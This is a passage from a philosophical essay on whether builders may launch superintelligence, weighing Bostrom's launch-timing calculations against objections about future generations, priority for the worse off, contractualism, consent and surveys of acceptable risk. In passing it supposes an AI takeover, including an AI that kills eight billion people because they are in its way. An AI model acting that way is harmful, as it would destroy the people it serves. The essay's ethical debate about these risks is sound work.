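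Suspending judgement doesn't help a utilitarian much, however, because the decision depends almost entirely on how valuable an AI civilisation would be compared with ours, and nobody knows how to make that comparison. Suppose again that the future lasts a billion years, and that a fifty-year delay lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point. Leaving other dangers aside, the delay is worthwhile if the AI civilisation would on average be even 0.0005% less valuable than ours. If it would be more valuable, a utilitarian should want it to replace us as soon as possible.

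An AI that kills eight billion people because they are in its way cares very little about other minds, and it may care just as little about the minds it creates. This is weak evidence against Barnett's symmetry, because such an AI might create no other minds or might treat its own kind well.

His argument is also an odd one for a builder to make to the public. People who fear that AI will kill their children won't feel better if they learn that the AI may be happy. They may accept being called speciesists for this.

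### How people judge extinction

Many people don't seem to treat extinction as a special kind of loss. Stefan Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked members of the public in Britain and the United States to compare a catastrophe that kills most people with one that kills everyone. The commenter who objected to the rounding error quotes their finding that participants, when asked in the plainest way, "do not find human extinction uniquely bad". Participants thought extinction should be prevented, but most saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and one that kills most people than between that and extinction.

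The same study found that more people judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider its long-term consequences, or described humanity dying out with less direct harm. Most people judged it uniquely bad when it meant losing a very good future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths. The answers people gave without these prompts may therefore reflect what comes to mind first more than a settled belief that future people don't matter. Builders of AI promise a very good future, so they are describing the case in which most people think extinction is bad for more than the deaths it causes.

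The commenter also cites behaviour as evidence. Birth rates are falling, political arguments are mostly about people now alive, and emissions keep rising despite decades of talk about the climate. Habryka answers that governments plan centuries ahead when storing nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived out happy lives. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on amenities for the living than on nuclear waste and the climate, and that by running up debts they may be doing future generations net harm.

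Both sides are partly right, because people give their descendants much less weight than themselves, but very few give them none. A parent who spends more on her holiday than on her son's education may be a bad parent, but we can't infer that she would risk his life for a longer holiday.

### The argument under Bostrom's paper

Habryka also attacks Bostrom's whole approach. He compares it to advising someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing other people, an aim he calls "deeply sociopathic". He argues that if our ancestors had followed the same analysis, each generation would have staked everything on "extremely tenuous chances of immortality", and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

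Suppose that people in 1600 had thirty years left on average, and that an alchemist offered them an elixir with a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 97% chance of killing everyone. Drinking it would have raised their life expectancy from 30 years to 42. If he had promised a million years, a one in 33,000 chance of success would have been enough to raise it. Had they drunk the elixir, we would almost certainly never have existed, and on a strict person-affecting view there would be nothing to regret in that.

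The alchemist objection shows that the person-affecting view, with no impatience or risk aversion, approves of absurd gambles as well as the AI builder's, so the view can't be the whole basis for approving his. It doesn't show that his gamble is absurd, because no alchemist could really offer a 3% chance, and a builder who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% is claiming a 90% chance of avoiding it.

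In his replies, Bostrom defends exploring what the view implies more than he defends the view itself. He would give it only a voice in what he calls a moral parliament, where each moral theory has influence in proportion to its plausibility. He says that philosophers routinely work out the implications of theories they don't hold, and that real governments base their decisions on far narrower concerns, since they care little even about living people in other countries. In earlier papers, including "Astronomical Waste", he adopted an impersonal view that is even further from how governments behave, and he asks whether Habryka would condemn those papers too. Habryka says he wouldn't, because he thinks they come closer to good decision-making.

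Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection, which doesn't require counting anyone who doesn't yet exist. Bostrom's calculation includes only the length and quality of living people's own lives. Those people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replies that although concern for children favours a later launch, people also love their parents, who need an earlier one. He thinks the two concerns may roughly cancel out. He adds that AI could help people understand the world, and that most of us already use devices we don't understand. He says the wish that the world not end belongs in an analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had "(lamely) set aside".

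That last reply has a serious gap because hardly anyone has an opposite wish that would cancel out the wish for humanity to survive. If each living person cared about humanity's survival as much as about living 1,400 years herself, the break-even risk for choosing between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to 49%. Her preferred wait would also change. The table compares the possibilities for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

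| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch | Average years left to people now alive | People now alive who die waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people's own years | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 | 21% |
| Their own years and, equally, humanity's survival | 17 years | 8% | 850 | 35% |
| Humanity's survival only, with other dangers at 0.1% a year | 38 years | 0.9% | 560 | 61% |

The first extra years of waiting reduce living people's expected years only slightly on average. Waiting 17 years instead of 9.4 lowers them by about 6% and more than halves the risk of extinction. A moderate concern for the future can therefore change the best date a good deal, even for someone who puts living people first.

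Another commenter reached a similar result by rerunning Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rises from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. If people would give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case he tried. But the loss would not be shared evenly. In the 11-year case, about a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch, while the rest would have a better chance of surviving it.

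Other critics worry about what readers will do with Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks AI may kill him before he is 65. He once wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking an older argument of Bostrom's literally, and he says he feels this even more strongly about the new one.

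### One per cent a year

Some people who care mainly about those now alive propose slowing AI only if each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. That threshold is close to the share of the world's population that dies each year, about 0.76%. If a successful launch would save nearly everyone, a year's delay would lead to roughly as many expected deaths among people now alive as a 0.76% chance of killing them all.

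Habryka objects that a society that consistently followed this rule would probably destroy itself within a century. If it accepted a 1% risk of extinction a hundred times, each time to save one year, its chance of surviving would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Someone replied that this gamble doesn't repeat. Once people have a superintelligence that does what they want, they have little left to gain from further risks of that kind, so they can stop. This reply is good if there is a single launch and the danger ends with it, but weaker if every new model carries its own risk or if a superintelligence keeps inventing things that are both useful and dangerous.

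Even with one launch, applying the rule one year at a time can lead to accepting a large risk. Suppose the risk is 30% today and would fall by 0.9 points a year for thirty years. No single year of delay passes the test, so under the rule the launch should happen now, at 30%, even though waiting the full thirty years would bring the risk down to 3%. On Bostrom's figures, people now alive are better off launching now, with an average of 980 years of life against about 660 if they wait, but humanity's chance of surviving the launch is 70% instead of 97%.

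The two views can conflict even when everyone alive gains. A technology might abolish all ordinary deaths but carry a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A person with forty years left could then expect a hundred, so everyone alive would have a reason to want it. But humanity could also expect to last only another hundred years, rather than the thousand it could expect if the annual risk were 0.1%.

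### Can a whole generation be selfish?

Suppose everyone alive voted for that technology, and each voter cared as much about every other living person as about herself. The voters wouldn't be selfish towards each other, but as a group they could still be selfish towards future generations, just as a family whose members are generous to each other can be selfish towards its neighbours.

Selfishness means giving other people's interests less weight than they are owed, so whether the voters are selfish depends on whether possible people are owed anything. If they are, the voters have taken sixty extra years each and left the loss to people who couldn't vote; otherwise, they have wronged nobody. How kind the voters are to one another doesn't settle this, and calling them selfish already assumes that possible people are owed something.

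The dispute under Bostrom's paper ended up roughly here. One participant told Habryka that person-affecting views "are certainly not selfish". He said that some people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold these views, and that it isn't obvious that creating new happy people is the altruistic thing to do while existing people are suffering. But he agreed with Kulveit that if you also ignore living people's hopes for their children and for humanity, you end up acting only on the views of selfish people. Habryka said he had been attacking that narrower combination.

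The person-affecting view has the strange implication that leaving people a damaged world could be worse than leaving nobody at all. A generation that poisons the rivers wrongs the descendants who will get ill, while a generation that gambles on advanced AI and goes extinct has no descendants to wrong. Defenders can point out that we judge parents in the same way, since we condemn people for neglecting a child but not for never having one. But couples who remain childless don't prevent everyone else from having children, as a failed launch would.

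It is reasonable to be suspicious of a moral view that offers its holder 1,400 years of life. A builder can test his sincerity by asking whether he ignores future people even when doing so works against him. To be consistent, he might oppose spending public money to protect the climate of 2200, or tell investors to count only customers already born when they assess the good the company will do. If he promises that superintelligence will make countless generations happy but leaves them out when he calculates the risk, he is counting them only when they help his case.

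## Whether the living all gain, and whether they must agree

People now alive wouldn't all want the same launch date, even if only they counted and a successful launch would give each of them 1,400 years of life.

### The young and the dying

If the only choice were between launching today and never launching, a healthy 20-year-old woman in a rich country and an 80-year-old man with about a year to live would nearly agree. She has about sixty years left, so launching gives her more years on average if the risk is below 96%. For him, the threshold is 99.9%. They disagree if they can wait. The table shows each person's average remaining years in the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

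| Launch | Risk at launch | Healthy 20-year-old | 80-year-old with a year to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 700 | 700 |
| In 9.4 years | 19% | 1,140 | 1 |
| In 30 years | 2% | 1,350 | 1 |

The best wait for her is about thirty years, because few people in rich countries die before fifty. He would launch at once at any risk up to about 90%. If he chooses the date, she loses 650 years on average, and if she chooses it, he loses 699. On Bostrom's figures, a wait of 9.4 years is best for the average person, but it would not work as a compromise because he would almost certainly be dead by then.

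The break-even risk depends on wealth as well as health. A software engineer in California might expect success to make a year of her life twice as good, while a man who scavenges at a rubbish dump might expect his to become ten times as good. If both have forty years left and discount the future at 3% a year, her break-even risk is 72% and his is 94%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that they may not say so, because they may also care about others. An old man, for example, may care more about his granddaughter's prospects than his own.

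The people with the most to gain from advanced AI may also be the least likely to receive its benefits. The rubbish picker's break-even risk is 94% only if he is as likely as the engineer to receive them. If he has only a one-in-ten chance, his break-even risk drops to 63%, below hers.

### Priority for the worse off

Many philosophers and some economists are prioritarians, who think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This differs from the claim that poor people get more out of the same money. Bostrom imagines a rich man who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so a hundred dollars would help him as much as it would help a poor man. A prioritarian would still give the money to the poor man.

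People who are badly off have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick among them can't wait for better odds. Bostrom therefore argues that giving them priority favours launching earlier than his averages suggest. He adds that poor people have fewer years left on average, and so less time to wait, because longer lives in rich countries more than offset the younger populations of poor countries.

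He doesn't calculate how much earlier the launch should be. In a world with a hundred healthy 20-year-olds for every dying man, the dying man's interests would have to count about 93 times as much as each 20-year-old's to justify launching today instead of in thirty years. About 62 million people die each year, fewer than one in a hundred. So unless the interests of the dying get enormous extra weight, most of the case for hurrying has to come from the much larger number of people who are poor, chronically ill or getting old.

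It also isn't obvious who is worse off. Bostrom describes a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both of them at thirty. Only one dose of a treatment is available, and it would let one of them live to fifty. If having lived fewer years gives a person a stronger claim, the ten-year-old should get it. Bostrom finds that implausible and thinks it more sensible to compare whole lifespans, which would give the two equal claims. By that measure, the worst-off people in rich countries are around eighty, because younger people can expect more decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most newborns will. Giving them priority again favours an early launch.

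The "full cup" view, on which years far beyond seventy add little, instead favors a later launch. If it is right, the 80-year-old has little to gain or lose from a launch. The 20-year-old could lose the fifty years she needs to fill her cup, which she would very probably have had without the launch. She gets priority, and she wants to wait. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best launch date significantly later, but he rejects the view for the reasons described earlier.

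Prioritarians who reject the full-cup idea still have a reason to wait. Bostrom judges who is worst off by how people would fare without superintelligence. But a ten-year-old who dies in a failed launch ends up far worse off than a man who dies at eighty while waiting. If priority goes to the people whose lives actually turn out worst, rather than to those with the worst prospects, it goes to the children a failed launch would kill. Prioritarians disagree about which standard to use, so prioritarianism doesn't clearly favour building superintelligence sooner.

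### What builders alone may gain

The people who successfully launch a superintelligence may also get money, fame and power that nobody else gets. Bostrom mentions the "disproportionate profits and glory" they might gain but leaves them out as beyond his paper's scope, though such rewards matter a great deal to the charge of selfishness.

Even a small private reward can lead a builder who wants to live to launch earlier. In the example above, launching after 7.4 years instead of 9.4 shortens the average person's expected life by about six years out of 910. A builder with average prospects would therefore prefer the earlier date if being first were worth slightly more than six years to him, which is less than 1% of what he can expect anyway. Everyone else loses the six years and gets no reward, and the chance of killing everyone rises from 19% to 23%.

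Few people will mind if superintelligence makes its builders rich by making everyone else richer too. But only one team can be first, and builders can gain power over other people only if those people lose some control over their own lives. A builder who wants to rule is therefore hoping for an outcome that many people would consider a disaster.

Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Dario Amodei more than money does. He bases this largely on the last paragraph of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which says that humanity has a way of finding the strength to prevail in the darkest circumstances. Häggström thinks this shows that Amodei sees himself as a kind of superhero. This is weak evidence, because many people end speeches this way without wanting to be the hero.

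Whatever Amodei's motives, the people who decide when to launch shouldn't be the ones who will become rich or famous by launching first. By the same standard, a judge who owns shares in a company doesn't hear its case, even if everyone believes she is honest. The surgeon also has a financial interest in operating, but the patient decides whether to have the operation.

### If everyone's prospects improve

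A builder might answer that the gains are real even if they are unequal. If *p* is 10% and everybody gets the treatment, a launch raises the 20-year-old's expected years from 60 to 1,260 and the dying man's from 1 to 1,260. It seems nobody can complain about a gamble that improves every living person's prospects.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, a moral theory built around complaints of this kind. On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To find those principles, we compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. In his best-known example, a technician is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon says they must free him however many millions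 are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment compares with the technician's pain.

This is harder to apply to risk, because a person may have no objection beforehand and a strong one afterwards. Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) describes a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a lasting disability. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of staying perfectly healthy and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick favours the second, even though about a thousand children will die, because it is the better prospect for every child and we can justify it to each of them in advance. In his book, Scanlon instead considered the harms people end up suffering, which would favour the first vaccine, but he later accepted that prospects are what should be judged.

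Frick's approach gives builders their best moral argument so far. The 20-year-old would rather wait, but at a starting risk of 10% she loses only about 120 years if the launch is immediate instead of on the date that suits her best. The dying man loses nearly 1,260 years if the launch waits for that date. If we compare their complaints one at a time, his is much stronger, and it doesn't matter that many more people are in her position. At a starting risk of 50%, their losses are nearly equal. Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break a tie between equally strong complaints, so the young would then have the better case.

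But this comparison treats putting someone in danger and failing to save her as grounds for the same kind of complaint. We don't let a surgeon take a one-in-ten risk with a healthy stranger's life to cure a dying patient, even if the patient has far more to gain. Unlike the stranger, the 20-year-old stands to gain something herself, but she can still object that the builders would be risking her life now when, by waiting, they could give her nearly all of the benefit at a fraction of the risk.

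Another problem with relying on prospects comes from a footnote in which Bostrom says that *p* can stand more generally for the fraction of humanity expected to die at launch. On that definition, a 97% chance that everybody dies is the same risk as the certain death of 97% of people. The reader who proposed killing 97% of humanity by lottery to give the rest 1,400 years took the idea from this footnote. Complaining that the lottery would separate families doesn't answer the objection, because the organisers could draw whole groups of relatives and friends together. The reader also applied the objection to smaller risks. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and the corresponding lottery would kill nearly a third of humanity.

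We can distinguish the lottery from the launch using a test from Frick, who asks whether a procedure can be divided into stages and each stage justified to everyone it affects. A policy of choosing a few children at random for fatal medical experiments might improve every child's prospects before the draw, but afterwards nobody can justify the experiment to the children who lost. The lottery fails in the same way, because its organisers would have to kill the losers after the draw had identified them. A launch has no such stage. Someone can therefore consistently condemn the lottery and still think a launch permissible, which the reader denied.

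Suppose, though, that a company has a chemical that would kill the third of humanity who carry an undetectable gene and give everyone else 1,400 years. Because no one could tell in advance who would die, releasing it into the air would raise each person's life expectancy from 40 years to about 930. Most people would still be appalled if the company released it without asking anyone. Since the average outcome would be excellent and the company wouldn't have singled out its victims, the most likely explanation is that it had no right to make the decision.

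### Asking eight billion people

A patient with heart disease decides for herself whether to have surgery. Häggström points out that even the taxi driver who wanted to jump the bridge asked his passengers first, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

It isn't clear how he could ask them. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient who understands the treatment is free to refuse it. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who sees a dilemma in extending this idea to large engineering projects. If everyone affected could veto a project, hardly any would go ahead, and much of the progress that made us rich would never have happened. If they couldn't, Hansson thinks we shouldn't call it informed consent, because people would have no right to opt out. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, raises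 the same problem, and Häggström considers it perhaps the closest comparison in the literature.

He concludes that AI companies need collective, democratic consent instead. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he says neither condition is met. He also thinks that even if the launch succeeded, it would be unjust without people's agreement, because it would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

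In his 2026 response to Bostrom, Häggström considers the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. He grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket ban, which he thinks goes too far. He also complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, which he says suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset".

That is unfair if it means Bostrom wants experts to decide. He has said that working out the trade-offs doesn't settle who should decide, and a doctor who publishes the survival rates for an operation hasn't forced anyone to have it. Häggström anticipates this defence. He thinks the disclaimers let Bostrom disown the paper's reckless implications whenever anyone objects, and that scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first. He has a point about how people may use the paper. But the dispute doesn't help a builder, who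 can't treat a calculation as permission, whatever its author intended.

A majority vote also has problems. If 60% of the world's people agreed to a launch, about 3.3 billion would not have. Nearly a third of the world's people are children, who couldn't vote, and many adults live under governments that don't hold free elections. An American election entirely about AI would give a say to about 4% of humanity. Häggström's proposal is still far more demanding than anything companies now do, though much less demanding than unanimity.

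Builders can also say that nobody has asked the dying man whether he consents to a ban. If a government closes the AI laboratories so that everyone else can wait for better odds, he may lose his only chance of surviving his cancer. This is a strong reason to give him a say, but not a veto. A patient may choose a dangerous operation for herself but not for everyone else on the ward, and building superintelligence would put everyone at risk.

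### Driving and other everyday risks

Decker thinks that anyone who objects to building AI because it endangers other people is a hypocrite. We all risk running somebody over when we drive to work, or giving a friend the flu when we talk to her, and we don't ask permission. In his view, people who reply that AI is much more dangerous are arguing about the size of the risk, and have therefore conceded that only consequences matter.

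He is right that we can't forbid every risk to others. But the size of a risk can matter even to people who believe in rights, just as a shove can violate your rights when an accidental brush on a crowded train doesn't. A 10% chance of killing everyone is also a far larger risk than driving. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people worldwide each year, according to the World Health Organization, while a 10% chance of killing everyone means 820 million expected deaths, or nearly 700 years of road deaths at that rate.

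Driving also differs from building AI in that drivers impose similar risks on each other. The American legal scholar George Fletcher argued in "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972) that liability should depend on whether risks are mutual in this way. Two careful drivers on the same road owe each other nothing merely for being there. A pilot whose plane falls on a farmhouse has endangered people who posed no such danger to him, so he should pay for the damage even if he flew carefully.

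Fletcher's distinction shows why "I would die too" doesn't make the risk fair. The pilot will probably die in the crash as well, but the risk isn't reciprocal, because the farmer wasn't flying over the pilot's house. Likewise, a farmer in Malawi who has never used a computer imposes no risk on an AI company comparable to the one it imposes on her. The staff of rival AI companies endanger each other in roughly the same way, so the risk may be reciprocal among them, but the other eight billion people don't endanger them in return.

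Fletcher's theory is about who should pay compensation, so this doesn't show that building superintelligence is wrong. He would let the pilot fly. But compensation is what makes it tolerable to impose a one-sided risk on somebody, and nobody could pay or receive it after extinction.

Hansson's own proposal avoids the dilemma over vetoes. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), he starts from a right not to have others put you at risk, though other considerations can override it. He argues that exposing you to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. In later work he adds that you should have as much influence over the risk as everyone who faces it can have without destroying the benefits. Road traffic roughly meets these conditions in many countries. Other drivers endanger you, but you can drive too, ambulances use the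 same roads to reach you, and you can vote for people who will lower the speed limit.

AI development might one day meet the first condition, if its benefits reach everyone and are worth the danger, but it doesn't meet the second. The farmer in Malawi has no influence over when a company in California launches a system, and no guarantee of getting any medicine it discovers. To satisfy Hansson, companies would need to bind themselves to share the benefits widely, and to give governments or publicly accountable inspectors the power to stop a launch. The independent evaluators that Amodei proposed would help people find out about the danger, but having access to a laboratory wouldn't give them the power to close it.

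Decker's own account of ethics also depends on what people would agree to. He sees no foundation for caring about strangers for their own sake, so he imagines the principles everyone would settle on in a negotiation, given that we can all make one another better or worse off. He believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. His only evidence is that people take risks every day for lesser pleasures, but his account requires him to know what they would agree to.

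### What people say they would accept

Häggström predicts a different answer. He says that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking for the prospect of living to 1,000, she wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was crazy. He has no data either, and both men could be right, since "some risk" might mean one in a thousand.

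In the most relevant survey, which is Australian, half of 933 respondents would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living twenty years longer (Noetel, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, 2026). The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). For a person with forty years left, twenty more would be worth a risk of up to 33% if every year counted equally, so someone who would accept exactly 1% is extremely cautious. If we extend her preferences using the kind of curve Bostrom uses, she would accept only about 8% for 1,400 years, and that is without counting the value of a stable climate.

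80% of respondents said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and most supported delays of as long as fifty years. If "catastrophic" means that everyone dies, the ten-year delay is worse than launching at once in Bostrom's basic model. Launching at once at 5% risk gives people 1,330 years of life on average, while launching ten years later at 0.5% gives them about 1,090, because more than a fifth of them die in the meantime.

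They may not have had such long lives in mind. By Noetel's description, respondents were told how much safer the delay would make them, but not that it might keep anyone from getting a cure for ageing. "Catastrophic" could also mean something less than extinction, and most of us have little sense of the difference between 0.5% and 5%. Australians are also unusually healthy and rich, so on Bostrom's account they have more reason than most people to wait. A survey of hospital patients in a poor country might get very different results.

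Of the respondents, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. Applied literally to a launch that might kill everyone, that limit would allow about 270 expected deaths. Respondents probably hadn't worked this out, and probably wouldn't hold to the limit if a launch could also cure their parents. Noetel, who favours mandatory safety testing, takes the answers as evidence that people will trust AI only when it is properly regulated. Only 23% trusted technology companies to make AI safe, which may be partly why so many refused the 1% gamble.

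Other surveys measure how worried people are about AI, not how much risk they would accept for a large enough benefit. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a survey of 2,010 adults, 46% of whom said that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. Elsewhere in its summary, the campaign writes that "most" people say this, but 46% is not a majority. The fieldwork ran from 20 to 28 January, according to *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026). In the United States, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. "Likely" meant a chance of at least 61%.

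A few researchers have been more precise, and the best-known figure is Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 2%, the risk of extinction he might accept. In his blog post "Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?" (2023), he wrote that he might take that risk so that we could all learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and not only for safety from other dangers. A 2% risk amounts to about 160 million expected deaths, for a benefit that a computer scientist may value more than most people do. Häggström puts the present risk in double digits and says his own limit is far lower, though he declines to name it. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

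Economists can derive a limit on acceptable risk instead of asking people for one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates the probability of extinction that a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for the faster growth that AI might bring. At one level of risk aversion, the limit is about 0.0028%, or some 230,000 expected deaths. It doesn't contradict Bostrom's much higher figures, because those weigh the risk against centuries of extra life rather than economic growth. But it is a useful check on builders who justify the danger mainly by promising to make people rich.

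A Faust parameter measures only the risk its owner would accept. Aaronson can take a 2% risk with his own life, but he can't accept it for a neighbour who would refuse 1%, and a company's decision to launch would expose them both. If humanity used the median person's limit, and the median person resembled Noetel's respondents, Aaronson would face more caution than he wants. A builder who launches at a *p* of 10% exceeds Aaronson's limit fivefold and the respondents' at least tenfold. The builder can answer that people would accept more risk if they knew that success might bring them centuries of life. These surveys don't rule that out, because none of them asked about that benefit, and an AI company could ask about it for very little money.
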